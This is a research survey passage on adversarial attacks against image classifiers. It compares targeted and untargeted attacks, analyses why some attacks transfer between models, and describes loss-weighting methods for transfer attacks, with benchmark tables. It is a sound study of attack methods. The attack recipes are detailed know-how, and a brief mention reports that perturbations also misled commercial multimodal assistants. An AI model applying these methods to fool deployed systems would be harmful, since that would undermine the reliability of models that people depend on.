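With the same budget and step-size schedule, the three-stage attack beat margin decomposition on 13 of 15 CIFAR-10 models, by an average of 0.15 points on those 13. All three of its losses combine several logits, so imbalanced gradients should have weakened it. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that margin decomposition may instead owe its success to switching between losses. However, their 15 models include none of the six that Ma and colleagues found most affected by imbalance. The suggestion may be right for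 typical defences, but it is untested on the models where decomposition helped most.

### What the top-ranked targets leave out

Croce and Hein's results for models with more than ten classes fall between two extremes. Trying other classes would gain nothing on a locally linear model if the runner-up were always the easiest class to reach, while nine targets would miss most of the reachable classes on ImageNet if any class could be the easiest. The table gives the share of images each model classified correctly.

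| Model and budget | No attack | Untargeted DLR | DLR with nine targets | All of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, first model, 8/255 | 59.23% | 31.66% | 28.48% | 28.42% |
| CIFAR-100, second model, 8/255 | 53.83% | 20.25% | 18.98% | 18.95% |
| ImageNet, max norm, 4/255 | 63.4% | 32.0% | 27.7% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ norm, 3 | 55.3% | 30.9% | 28.3% | 28.3% |

The untargeted attack changed the label of most of the images that the targeted one did, but 4% to 12% fewer overall. Part of the gap comes from the untargeted attack having fewer runs. Part may be peculiar to its DLR loss, which raises the logit of the most probable wrong class while lowering that of the second most probable. Even so, pushing toward whichever wrong class is currently most probable seems to miss more images on these models than the 2% it missed on the TRADES network for CIFAR-10.

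The last column supports the clean ranking. The cross-entropy attack and Square Attack can end in any wrong class, yet adding them and FAB to the nine-target attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points. If many images could reach only a class below the top nine, these attacks should have found some of them. But they are weaker and could have missed such classes for the same reasons that untargeted attacks miss others. Gao and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100 is stronger evidence because it targeted all 99 wrong classes, and the top three still accounted for over 99% of the successes.

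All these gains come from defended models. Against the normally trained CIFAR-10 network in Ma and colleagues' experiments, PGD succeeded on every image, so trying more target classes could not raise the success rate. For such a network, several wrong classes may be reachable within the perturbation budget, and the class the image reaches then depends on the attack's path. A high success rate for the top-ranked targets doesn't show that an untargeted attack would have reached those classes.

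## Whether a second model makes the same mistake

An attacker with white-box access can read the victim model's class ranking and choose targets from it. An attacker who has only a surrogate model knows only the surrogate's ranking, which helps predict the victim's wrong class only if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Three outcomes

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, sort the results of a transfer by the class that the victim predicts. Suppose that an attack makes the surrogate classify a cat as a dog. If the victim still answers "cat", the example has not fooled it. If it answers "frog", it has made a different mistake, and if it answers "dog", it has made the same mistake. Write $F_2(x')$ for the victim's answer and $y_1$ for the surrogate's wrong class. The two rates are

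$$P_{\text{same}} = P\big[F_2(x') = y_1\big], \qquad P_{\text{different}} = P\big[F_2(x') \notin \{y, y_1\}\big]$$

Both rates cover only adversarial examples that fool the surrogate and were made from images both models classify correctly. Their sum is the usual untargeted transfer rate. *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) uses a stricter definition, counting a transfer only if both models give the same label, so its rates are not comparable with the usual ones.

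Waseda and colleagues used three ten-class datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger photographs). They attacked 2,000 images from each with a single gradient step and with ten-step PGD, both untargeted and with randomly drawn targets. The $\ell_2$ budget was 1 for the first two datasets and 5 for STL-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

The researchers used four small networks for Fashion-MNIST and five convolutional networks for the photographs (two VGGs, two ResNets and a DenseNet). To vary how similar the surrogate and victim were, they trained each design three times, twice from the same initial weights, and also used earlier versions of the surrogate as victims. They measured similarity by moving each image in the surrogate's attack direction and comparing the distances to the two models' decision boundaries.

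Most of the victims' errors were the same mistake the first model made. If the victims had picked among the nine wrong classes at random, about 11% would have matched. Matches were more common between similar models, with a correlation below −0.90 between boundary difference and the same-mistake rate. The same-mistake rate also had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall transfer rate, which is less surprising given that same mistakes make up most of the transfers.

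In every case, some adversarial examples caused the second model to make a different mistake from the surrogate. With single-step targeted attacks on STL-10, about 20% of the examples did so even when the second model had the same design and initial weights as the surrogate. Larger perturbations caused both models to make the same mistake more often, but the rate of different mistakes stayed about constant or rose.

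The rates also depend on how finely the classes divide the images. On a set of 100 aircraft variants, untargeted attacks still caused both models to make the same mistake in many cases, although a random choice would match only about 1% of the time. When the victim model made a different mistake after an untargeted single-step attack, it tended to predict another aircraft from the same manufacturer. Counting only identical labels therefore understates how much the models agree.

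### Why chosen targets seldom carry over

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran a similar comparison on ImageNet. They used 100 images that VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets all classified correctly. For each image, they picked by hand a target class very different in meaning from the true one. The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

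The untargeted examples changed the victim's label in 61% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Random noise of about the same size changed it in 14% to 33%. But when the attack had a target class, the victim predicted that class in at most 4% of cases, and the target was among its five most probable classes in at most 11%. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes a later large study that also found no transfer of targets between architectures.

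Even so, two models often made the same untargeted error. Liu and colleagues found that when both models in a pair misclassified an example made on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in 12% to 40% of cases, out of 999 possible wrong labels. In other pairwise results, the labels matched in 24% to 43% of joint errors for two ResNets, and in 13% to 23% for models from different families. Each of these figures rests on fewer than 100 images.

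These results are compatible if the perturbation changes the victim's logits less than the surrogate's. In the four-class example, the surrogate's clean logits are 6, 3, 2 and 0. Suppose the victim ranks the classes in the same order with slightly different logits, and each of its logits changes by only part of the change in the surrogate's. The untargeted attack is the idealised four-step attack from before. The targeted attack raises C's logit by 4 and lowers the true logit by 4, which makes the surrogate predict C.

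| Victim's logits | True class | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | True class |
| Untargeted, half the effect | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.8 | −0.5 | A |
| Aimed at C, half the effect | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | True class |
| Aimed at C, 60% of the effect | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | A |

The untargeted attack pushes towards a class that was already close to winning on both models, so half the effect is enough. C starts too far behind on the victim for half the effect to work. In the last row, the victim wrongly predicts its own runner-up instead of C, which is a different mistake. This would also explain why Ozbulak and colleagues found that 71.1% of transferred examples ended in one of the victim's top 5 classes for the clean input, although the attacker had drawn the targets at random.

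The starting image should matter too, since a target that fails for one image may work for another. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) found large differences between starting classes in attacks between models that share no classes. One attack targeted "lizard" on the surrogate to make the victim predict "snake". It succeeded on 84% of monkey images but only 32% of clothing images. But the best starting class changed with the target, and the paper does not report how the victims ranked the target before the attack.

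A shared ranking is unlikely to explain all the matches on ImageNet. On the examples made for VGG-16, "jigsaw puzzle" was the most common wrong label for VGG-16 and all three ResNets, at 8% to 15% of images, and "prayer rug" was the most common for GoogLeNet. These classes can hardly rank second for so many unrelated photographs. They are patterned, like the dominant labels of universal perturbations, which suggests that a perturbation this large can partly outweigh the image. But these common labels account for few of the matches. If two models' wrong labels were independent and occurred at those frequencies, they would match on only about 2% to 3% of the images both models misclassify.

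### Similar rankings or similar features

Two models may make the same mistake because they learned from the same data and therefore rank the wrong classes similarly. They would then have the same weak spots whatever the perturbation contained.

The other explanation is that the perturbation itself contains features of the wrong class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that people don't recognise. A small perturbation can change them. On this view, an attack that makes a model label a cat "dog" adds faint patterns that really are typical of dogs, so a second model that learned the same patterns would also label the image "dog".

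Waseda and colleagues extend this to cases where models make different mistakes. A perturbation might contain both dog patterns and frog patterns, and a model that relies more on the frog patterns would answer "frog". In their mathematical example, which has two classes and many weak features, two linear classifiers both reach over 99% accuracy, but one gives most weight to the later features and the other to the earlier ones. An attack that reverses the first half of the features affects those carrying a quarter of the first classifier's total weight and three quarters of the second's. The first classifier's accuracy stays above 90%, while the second's falls below 10%.

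They then tested whether a single perturbation can hold the features of two classes:

1. For each training image, draw one random target class for model $F_1$ and another for model $F_2$.
2. Run PGD on the sum of the two losses, so that the same altered image moves $F_1$ towards its target and $F_2$ towards the other.
3. Make two copies of the altered training set. Label one with the first set of targets and the other with the second.
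4. Train new networks on each copy and test them on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

Nearly all the labels in both copies look wrong to a person. Because the targets are random, an image's visible content does not help predict its label, so a network can score above 10% on the test only by learning something useful from the perturbations.

| Models attacked (CIFAR-10) | Network trained afterwards | Labelled with $F_1$'s targets | Labelled with $F_2$'s targets |
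|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 10.2% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 53.9% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s, same initial weights | ResNet-18 | 50.1% | 59.2% |
| Two ResNet-18s, same initial weights | VGG-16 | 54.1% | 58.9% |

Most of the results are far above 10%, as are those for Fashion-MNIST and STL-10, so the perturbations contained useful patterns for both classes. The exception is the ResNet-18 trained on VGG-16's targets. Waseda and colleagues count its 10.2% as better than chance, but it is practically equal to chance. A VGG-16 learned a great deal from the same images and labels, so the two designs may use features differently, or the ResNet's training may have failed.

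The experiment shows that non-robust features can cause a second model to make a different mistake. It does not show that they cause most of the mistakes in ordinary transfers, because the attack had access to both models and forced them towards different classes. Waseda and colleagues say that other mechanisms may contribute. The experiment also does not rule out an influence from similar rankings. Choosing the targets at random helped detect the features, but it kept the clean ranking out of the experiment, so the ranking's influence was not measured.

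Another of their results seems to count against the ranking but does not rule it out. In a targeted PGD attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, 4,586 examples fooled the surrogate, a ResNet-18. The victim, a VGG-16, classified 3,910 of these correctly, made the same mistake as the surrogate on 426 and made a different one on 250. The same mistake therefore accounts for 63% of the victim's errors. The targets were random, so a victim that always chose its own runner-up class would match the target only 11% of the time. However, about 510 of the 4,586 targets would have been the victim's runner-up by chance. If the attack transferred mainly on those images, the ranking could account for all 426 matches.

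Waseda and colleagues also attacked the ResNet-18 together with a DenseNet-121, expecting the perturbation to keep only features that both models use. VGG-16 then made the same mistake on 842 images, and different mistakes fell from 250 to 216. They take the fall as support for their explanation, but the increase in same mistakes is better evidence. The joint attack fooled the ResNet-18 on only 3,012 images, so the rate of different mistakes, as they define it, rose from 5.5% to 7.2%.

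The two explanations may also describe the same thing from different sides. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, trained 20 ResNet-18s on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and extracted the main directions of variation in each network's last layer. The more images contained one of these features, the more of the networks had learned it, and pairs that shared more features tended to share more errors. Common data thus lead to common features, and those features help to determine the ranking. (The experiment did not test whether the features were robust.)

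To test how much similar class rankings contribute to shared mistakes, researchers could compare images on which the two models have the same runner-up before the attack with images on which they have different runners-up. If the models made the same mistake almost as often when their runners-up differed, similar rankings could not be the main cause. Neither Waseda and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report this comparison.

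### Agreement without an attack

They also don't report how often two models share a runner-up on clean images, which would be the natural baseline for a same-mistake rate. The closest substitute is how often models agree when they make ordinary errors. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, define misclassification agreement for this purpose. It uses only the images that both systems get wrong:

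$$MA = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of these images on which the two models give the same wrong answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their answers were independent but each model's overall class frequencies stayed the same. An agreement of 0 means the models match as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always match. For VGG-16's errors in the 5,000-image test, $p_o$ is 0.63. If each model gave all ten classes equally often on these images, $p_e$ would be 0.10 and the agreement would be 0.59.

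Xu and colleagues applied the measure to distorted photographs and to ImageNet-A, a set of natural images that are hard for classifiers. Agreement was highest between two models and lowest between a model and a person. Models therefore share wrong answers even without an attacker, and visible resemblance between classes cannot be the whole reason, or people would share those answers too. On ImageNet-A, convolutional networks other than Inception agreed with vision transformers about as much as with one another.

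Other studies measure only whether two models fail on the same images, not whether they choose the same wrong class. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that convolutional networks' failures overlap more than people's do. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), changing the architecture reduced the overlap only slightly more than random variation in the hardware's calculations did. Changing the training data mattered more. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), two models of different designs trained on ordinary ImageNet usually overlapped more than two ResNet-50s did when one of them was trained on a version with altered textures. This suggests that the agreement comes from shared training data.

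Models also tend to confuse the same classes, and they probably agree on lower-ranked answers too. Six architectures in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications* (2020) all confused cats with dogs and cars with trucks. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that models' second and third answers matched a fuller set of acceptable labels far more often than chance, although training had used one label per image. According to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), about 20% of ImageNet validation images have more than one valid label. On such an image, two models may share a runner-up because it is also correct. If an attack brings that label to the top in both models, it is counted as a shared mistake even though the label is valid.

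### Transformers and image-text models

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) covers newer models but measures something slightly different. It starts from images that a model already gets wrong and checks whether the wrong answer persists after a perturbation. The wrong answer persisted in 61% of cases when at least three quarters of the models from other families also gave it on the clean image, and in 27% when at most a quarter did. In a second, more diverse test, the figures were 19% and 6%. Shared errors are evidently more stable, but the comparison does not control for confidence, and a confident wrong answer would be harder to change anyway.

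*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of convolutional networks, transformers and image-text models on distorted photographs with people's errors. The image-text models were most consistently the closest to people, but no type of model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. The study does not report how often the types of model agree with each other.

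For chosen targets, the 2016 account is out of date. Liu and colleagues themselves raised the success rate on an unseen model to between 11% and 46% by attacking four models at once. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used several public CLIP models to make targeted examples that also misled commercial systems, including versions of Grok and ChatGPT. In one of these examples, a person can make out fragments of words and a figure resembling Elon Musk with a cigarette. That perturbation carries features of its target that very different models respond to, as the feature explanation predicts. But people recognise some of these features too, so they are not all non-robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

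*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) used CLIP models to produce universal perturbations that transfer to other models and tasks. It tests whether the perturbation disrupts the victim model, so it doesn't show whether two image-text models would predict the same wrong class under an untargeted attack.

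## Transfer attacks that change the weight of the wrong classes

An attacker using a surrogate model normally increases the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient weights each wrong class by the surrogate's probability for it. If the victim model ranks the classes differently, the attack pushes mostly towards a class that has low probability under the victim. Some attacks therefore weight the classes by the victim's probabilities instead. Others spread the weight more evenly over the wrong classes.

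### Weights from the victim

The gradient aligned attack from Yang and colleagues suits an attacker who can send the victim a few images and read the class probabilities that come back, but who doesn't know its parameters. With $s$ for the surrogate and $v$ for the victim, and leaving out a constant factor, the loss is

$$L_{GA} = -(1-p_y^{v})\,z_y^{s} + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j^{v}\, z_j^{s}$$

The attacker treats the victim's probabilities as fixed numbers, so the gradient is

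$$\nabla_x L_{GA} = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j^{v}\, \nabla_x\big(z_j^{s} - z_y^{s}\big)$$

This is the usual sum of pairwise gradients, except that the gradients come from the surrogate and the weights from the victim.

Suppose that the surrogate's logits are again 6 for the true class, 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, but the victim's are 5.5, 1.5, 3 and −0.5. Ordinary cross-entropy on the surrogate gives A 70.5% of the weight on the wrong classes and B 25.9%. The aligned loss gives A 17.8% and B 79.8%, so the attack pushes towards B, the victim's runner-up, from the first step.

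The attack takes ten steps and spaces its queries evenly. With five queries it works like this:

1. Before every second step, starting with the first, send the current image to the victim and store the probabilities.
2. Compute the aligned gradient on the surrogate, using the latest stored probabilities.
3. Scale the gradient to an $\ell_1$ norm of 1 and add it to the running total of the earlier ones.
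4. Under the max norm, move each pixel value by the step size in the direction of the total's sign, and stay within the budget.

The running total is called momentum. With ordinary cross-entropy in step 2 and no queries, the procedure is MI-FGSM, a standard transfer attack.

### What a few queries add

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, with VGG16 as the victim. The surrogate was a ResNet50, alone or together with a ResNet152, an Inception v3 and a MobileNet-v2. The strongest competitor was GFCS, which also combines surrogate gradients with queries. The table gives the share of images that the victim misclassified, with budgets of 8/255 for the max norm and about 12.27 for the $\ell_2$ norm. The table also includes MI-FGSM, which Yang and colleagues tested separately.

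| Attack | Surrogates | Most queries per image | $\ell_2$ norm | Max norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 0 | | 47.0% |
| GFCS | 1 | 5 | 69.6% | 35.5% |
| Gradient aligned | 1 | 5 | 80.7% | 55.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 4 | 0 | | 71.0% |
| GFCS | 4 | 5 | 77.4% | 44.1% |
| Gradient aligned | 4 | 5 | 93.5% | 75.4% |

With four surrogates, the gradient aligned attack beat GFCS by 16.1 percentage points under the $\ell_2$ norm and 31.3 under the max norm. Most of the max-norm lead has little to do with the weights, because MI-FGSM beat GFCS by 26.9 points without making any queries. Using the victim's probabilities added only the remaining 4.4 points, compared with 8.9 when there was one surrogate.

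GFCS may also have had an unfavourable setting. Under the max norm, Yang and colleagues gave the competing query attacks a step size of 8/255, the whole budget, and they blame large steps for another competitor's erratic results. The tables contain no $\ell_2$ result without queries, so the 16.1-point lead can't be divided in the same way.

In a second comparison, Yang and colleagues used the aligned loss in existing transfer attacks. With one surrogate, MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 47.0% to 57.1%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the aligned version needs queries and the ordinary version makes none. The researchers don't state how many queries the aligned version made, but it was probably ten, one per step, since the same attack has only ten steps and reached 55.9% with five queries.

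With one surrogate, the aligned loss raised the success of four other transfer attacks by 4.0 to 8.1 points. With four surrogates, it raised the success of the three attacks tested by 3.2 to 5.8 points. Several surrogates probably estimate the victim's ranking better than one does, so less is left to correct with queries.

The victim's probabilities also helped against models that the attacker never queried. Yang and colleagues made examples on ResNet50 using class weights from VGG16, then tested them on four other models. The average success rate rose from 65.0% to 67.1% for one underlying attack and from 67.7% to 72.3% for another. For the second attack, the gain was largest on VGG19, a close relative of VGG16, at 7.7 points, and smallest on ResNet152, at 1.9 points. This pattern would be expected if related models rank the wrong classes similarly, though the test covered only four models.

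### Two settings in the surrogate's softmax

An attacker who cannot query the victim model can still change how the loss uses the surrogate's ranking of the classes. *Fuzziness-tuned* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the gap in attack success between the surrogate and the victims. On ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255, even strong transfer attacks fooled the surrogate about 35 percentage points more often than the victims.

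They use the true class's logit on the surrogate, which they call "fuzziness", to measure how much damage an attack has done. If the logit stays too high, the damage is too slight to fool the victim. Lowering it further eventually stops helping, because the attack then exploits peculiarities of the surrogate. To control this, they multiply the true logit by a number $K$ and divide all the logits by a temperature $T$ before softmax. Write $\tilde p_j$ for the resulting probabilities. The gradient becomes

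$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j \neq y} \tilde p_j\, \nabla_x\big(z_j - K z_y\big)$$

$K$ sets the balance between lowering the true logit and raising the wrong ones, and the true class gets $K/(K+1)$ of the total weight. How the rest is split among the wrong classes depends only on $T$. The table shows the weights on the clean image in the four-class example, scaled so that the wrong-class weights add up to 1.

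| Setting | True class | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ = 1, $T$ = 1 (ordinary cross-entropy) | −1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| $K$ = 2, $T$ = 1 | −2 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| $K$ = 1, $T$ = 4 | −1 | 0.444 | 0.346 | 0.210 |
| $K$ = 1, $T$ without limit | −1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Yang and colleagues made adversarial examples on one surrogate at a time, always with a budget of 8/255, and averaged the success rate over five undefended victim models. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 12.69 points, from 71.80% to 84.49%, with SINI-FGSM, an attack that averages gradients over copies of the image with pixel values scaled by different amounts. The tuned version also fooled the surrogate more often, 98.4% of the time compared with 93.5%, so on CIFAR-10 the original attack could be improved even on the surrogate.

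On ImageNet, the attacks already fooled the surrogate almost every time, and the paper's headline gain is 4.14 points. That figure excludes FIA, an attack in the paper's tables that disrupts the middle-layer features that matter most for the true class. FIA normally identifies these features from the true logit alone. When Yang and colleagues used the tuned loss to identify them instead, average success on ImageNet rose by up to 9.5 points, from 57.08% to 66.58%. The 4.14-point gain is the better measure of what reweighting does for an attack that already uses cross-entropy, because FIA had previously made no use of the wrong classes' logits.

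Raising $K$ above 1 helped most attacks on CIFAR-10, whereas on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the gains came from a higher temperature $T$. Yang and colleagues chose both settings by comparing success rates on the victims. An attacker with no access to the victim would have to guess the settings or tune them on other models, so the gains are closer to the best case than to what such an attacker should expect.

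They argue that the temperature works by steadying the direction of the attack. At a high temperature the weights hardly depend on the probabilities, so the gradient changes only when the logit gradients change. The proof assumes that the logit gradients are at right angles to each other, and it shows only that an upper limit on the angle between two nearby gradients is lowest at infinite temperature, so the actual angle could behave differently.

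Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide some independent support in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*. They found that gradients computed near the clean image transfer better than later ones, which tend to fit the surrogate too closely. Adding one round of gradients from near the clean image before the main attack clearly improved transfer, and the benefit levelled off after about five rounds. In the idealised four-step attack, the cross-entropy weight gathers on A as the attack proceeds, so it is more spread out in the early gradients. Guo and colleagues did not test whether this is why early gradients transfer better.

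### Equal weight for every class

The relative cross-entropy loss removes the ranking from the weights altogether. It subtracts the average cross-entropy over all $C$ classes from the cross-entropy of the true class:

$$L_{RCE} = -\log p_y + \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c$$

Each logarithm contains the same log-sum of exponentials, so those terms cancel. What remains is the average logit minus the true logit:

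$$L_{RCE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} z_c - z_y$$

In the four-class example, this is 2.75 − 6 = −3.25. The loss keeps rising as the true class falls further below the others, so raising it tends to push that class down the ranking, not just out of first place. On ImageNet, every wrong class, including the runner-up, gets 1/999 of the wrong classes' total weight. Yang and colleagues show that, as the temperature grows, fuzziness tuning with $K$ = 1 approaches the same direction.

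If spreading the weight were always better, relative cross-entropy would beat ordinary cross-entropy. *Fuzziness-tuned* reports results for both losses with SINI-FGSM and with VMI-FGSM, which adjusts its gradient using random points near the image. Each figure is the average success rate on five victim models.

| Dataset and surrogate | SINI, ordinary | SINI, relative | SINI, tuned | VMI, ordinary | VMI, relative | VMI, tuned |
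|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 71.8% | 84.0% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 75.8% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 82.6% | 89.5% | 90.1% | 86.4% | 83.8% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 65.2% | 72.7% | 74.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 75.2% | 86.6% | 87.1% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 58.9% | 57.6% | 60.5% | 61.2% | 57.1% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 63.1% | 65.0% | 67.1% | 65.2% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
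| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 60.3% | 63.7% | 64.5% | 62.5% | 60.5% | 64.8% |

Relative cross-entropy beat the ordinary loss in six of the seven SINI rows but only two of the seven VMI rows. The tuned loss was best in every row, but its settings were the ones that worked best on these victim models, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Still, the VMI results suggest that giving the wrong classes completely equal weight goes too far, because an infinite temperature would have worked best if only steadiness mattered.

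VA-I-FGSM moves weight away from the runner-up in a different way. It modifies the basic iterative method by adding gradients for other classes to the gradient for the true class. It also takes larger steps and lets the image leave the permitted region during the attack. In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (February 2026) found that it raised the success rate from 36.5% to 53.2% on VGG-16, but only from 7.5% to 9.6% on a vision transformer. The larger steps could account for some or all of these gains.

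### Following the ranking or spreading the weight

The two approaches conflict only if the attacker knows how the victim ranks the wrong classes. Suppose the surrogate and the victim have different runners-up, and each of the victim's logits changes by half as much as the surrogate's. The table shows the victim's logits after four idealised steps.

| Weights used on the surrogate | True class | A | B | C | Victim's answer |
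|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | True class |
| Surrogate's probabilities | 3.50 | 3.16 | 3.31 | −0.46 | True class |
| Equal | 3.50 | 2.17 | 3.67 | 0.17 | B |
| Victim's probabilities | 3.50 | 1.74 | 4.72 | −0.47 | B |

Ordinary cross-entropy spends most of its effort on A, the surrogate's runner-up, and fails. Equal weights waste some effort on C but give B enough to win. The victim's probabilities do much better than either. (The last row assumes a query before every step. In this example, a single query with the clean image would also be enough.)

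Spreading the weight across the wrong classes weakens the attack when the surrogate and the victim agree on the runner-up. Suppose the victim's logits are 5.5 for the true class, 3.2 for the runner-up, A, and 1.5 and −0.5 for the other two classes, and only 35% of each logit change on the surrogate carries over to the victim. With the surrogate's probabilities as weights, A rises to 4.36 and overtakes the true class, which falls to 4.10. With equal weights, A reaches only 3.67, and the attack fails.

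The approach that helps therefore depends mainly on the attacker's access to the victim model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the victim's ranking of the wrong classes directly. An attacker who can make a few queries should follow the victim's leading classes. With no queries, the surrogate's ranking is useful but unreliable evidence of the victim's, so a moderate temperature is a reasonable compromise. The tuned results for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are consistent with this, but nobody has separately analyzed the images on which the surrogate and victim share a runner-up class.

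Knowing the victim's class ranking helps more when the budget is small, because the attack has less room to push up classes that won't win. With a large budget, the attack can raise the victim's runner-up above the true class even with poorly chosen weights. This is an inference from the example, since neither of the two papers by Yang's group compares different class weights at several budgets.

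In this simple model, equal weights raise all the wrong logits together. Their order stays as it was on the clean image, so the surrogate and the victim each predict their own runner-up rather than a remote class. Here the surrogate would predict A and the victim B, whereas weights from the victim would lead both to predict B. Spreading the weight across the wrong classes should therefore lower the rate at which both models make the same mistake, even where it raises the success rate.

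### Weight on a single chosen class

In a targeted attack, the conflict takes another form. The attacker knows which class to raise, but not which classes stand in its way on the victim. For a target $t$, lowering the cross-entropy moves the image along

$$\nabla_x \log p_t = \sum_{j \neq t} p_j\,\nabla_x(z_t - z_j)$$

The surrogate's probabilities determine which non-target classes the attack suppresses. If C is the target in the four-class example, the true class gets about 94% of the downward weight on the clean image. As the target's probability approaches 1, the whole gradient shrinks until rounding becomes a problem, and its direction still depends on how the surrogate divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

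*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao et al., 2021) proposed a simpler loss, the logit loss, which is the target class's logit, $z_t$. The attack raises this logit over many steps, typically 300. The gradient, $\nabla_x z_t$, contains no probabilities, so it doesn't fade when the surrogate becomes confident, and it gives no weight to competing classes that may be unimportant on the victim model.

The lower a target ranks on the clean input, the harder it should be to reach. Consider the victim with B as its runner-up, and suppose the attack changes only the target's logit and half of that change transfers to the victim. For the target to win on the victim, its logit on the surrogate must rise by more than 5 points if the target is B, 8 if it is A and 12 if it is C. On ImageNet, a random target has about a 1% chance of being among the ten highest-ranked wrong classes, so success rates for random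 targets mostly describe classes far down the ranking.

Those rates were very low in the tests of the gradient aligned loss, which also used random targets. MI-FGSM with one surrogate moved the victim, VGG16, to the target on 0.2% of images, while a random target would be the victim's runner-up on the clean image about 0.1% of the time. Weights from the victim raised the rate to 0.5%. They added more percentage points when the underlying attack was stronger, raising the rate from 1.7% to 3.8% for MI-FGSM with four surrogates and from 6.9% to 12.0% for an attack that samples 20 variants of a single surrogate. In this method, the attacker uses queries to find which other classes the victim still scores above the target.

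### Loss changes compared with other methods

Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. Most of the untargeted attacks used a ResNet-50 surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 16/255, which is twice the budget in the two studies by Yang's group. The researchers measured success on eight undefended models, including the surrogate, and five defences.

The averages over all thirteen models favour attacks that use several surrogates, because each surrogate also counts as a victim. The last column therefore averages only the four transformer-based models, which none of these attacks used as a surrogate.

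| Attack | Main change | Average, all 13 | Average, 4 transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | None | 27.7% | 12.3% |
| VA-I-FGSM | Gradients for other classes, larger steps | 32.3% | 13.8% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 38.3% | 22.8% |
| Fuzziness tuning | MI-FGSM with a tuned softmax | 36.5% | 22.3% |
| DIM | MI-FGSM with random resizing and padding | 49.6% | 40.5% |
| OPS | Many transformations and random perturbations | 91.2% | 94.8% |
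| Plain ensemble | Four surrogates | 66.8% | 54.4% |
| MBA | Models sampled around the surrogates | 74.1% | 71.0% |

Fuzziness tuning did slightly worse than the MI-FGSM attack it modifies, with a reported average of 36.5% against 38.3%. (Its individual results actually average 37.3%, which is still lower.) The larger budget may be one reason, and settings that suited the original victim models may not have suited these. The benchmark results don't show that changing the softmax reliably helps. Randomly resizing and padding the image, a similarly simple change, raised the overall average by 11.3 points.

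BFA, the strongest attack with a new objective, averaged 71.6%. It changes which internal features the attack disrupts rather than how much weight each wrong class gets. Using four surrogates with the original loss worked far better on the transformers than any change to the class weights in the table. OPS did even better with a single surrogate.

Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons across categories, because an attacker can combine the methods. They also note that many of the strongest attacks compute gradients for numerous copies of each image, which takes much more computation than changing a loss. New class weights add almost no computation and can be combined with most of these attacks. In the 2023 experiments, the tuned loss still added a few points to SINI-FGSM, which already averages over several copies. The tuned loss has not been tested with OPS, which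 already succeeds 95% of the time in the transformer results and so leaves little room for improvement there.

The choice of loss seems to matter more when the attacker chooses the target class. With 300 steps and one surrogate, the logit loss reached the target in 14.8% of cases overall and 10.8% on the four transformers. A plain ensemble of four surrogates averaged 26.2% overall, but almost all of that came from three of its own surrogates, and it reached only 0.6% on the transformers. Input transformations also did better here. L2T, which learns a combination of transformations during the attack, reached 56.6% overall and 73.7% on the transformers.
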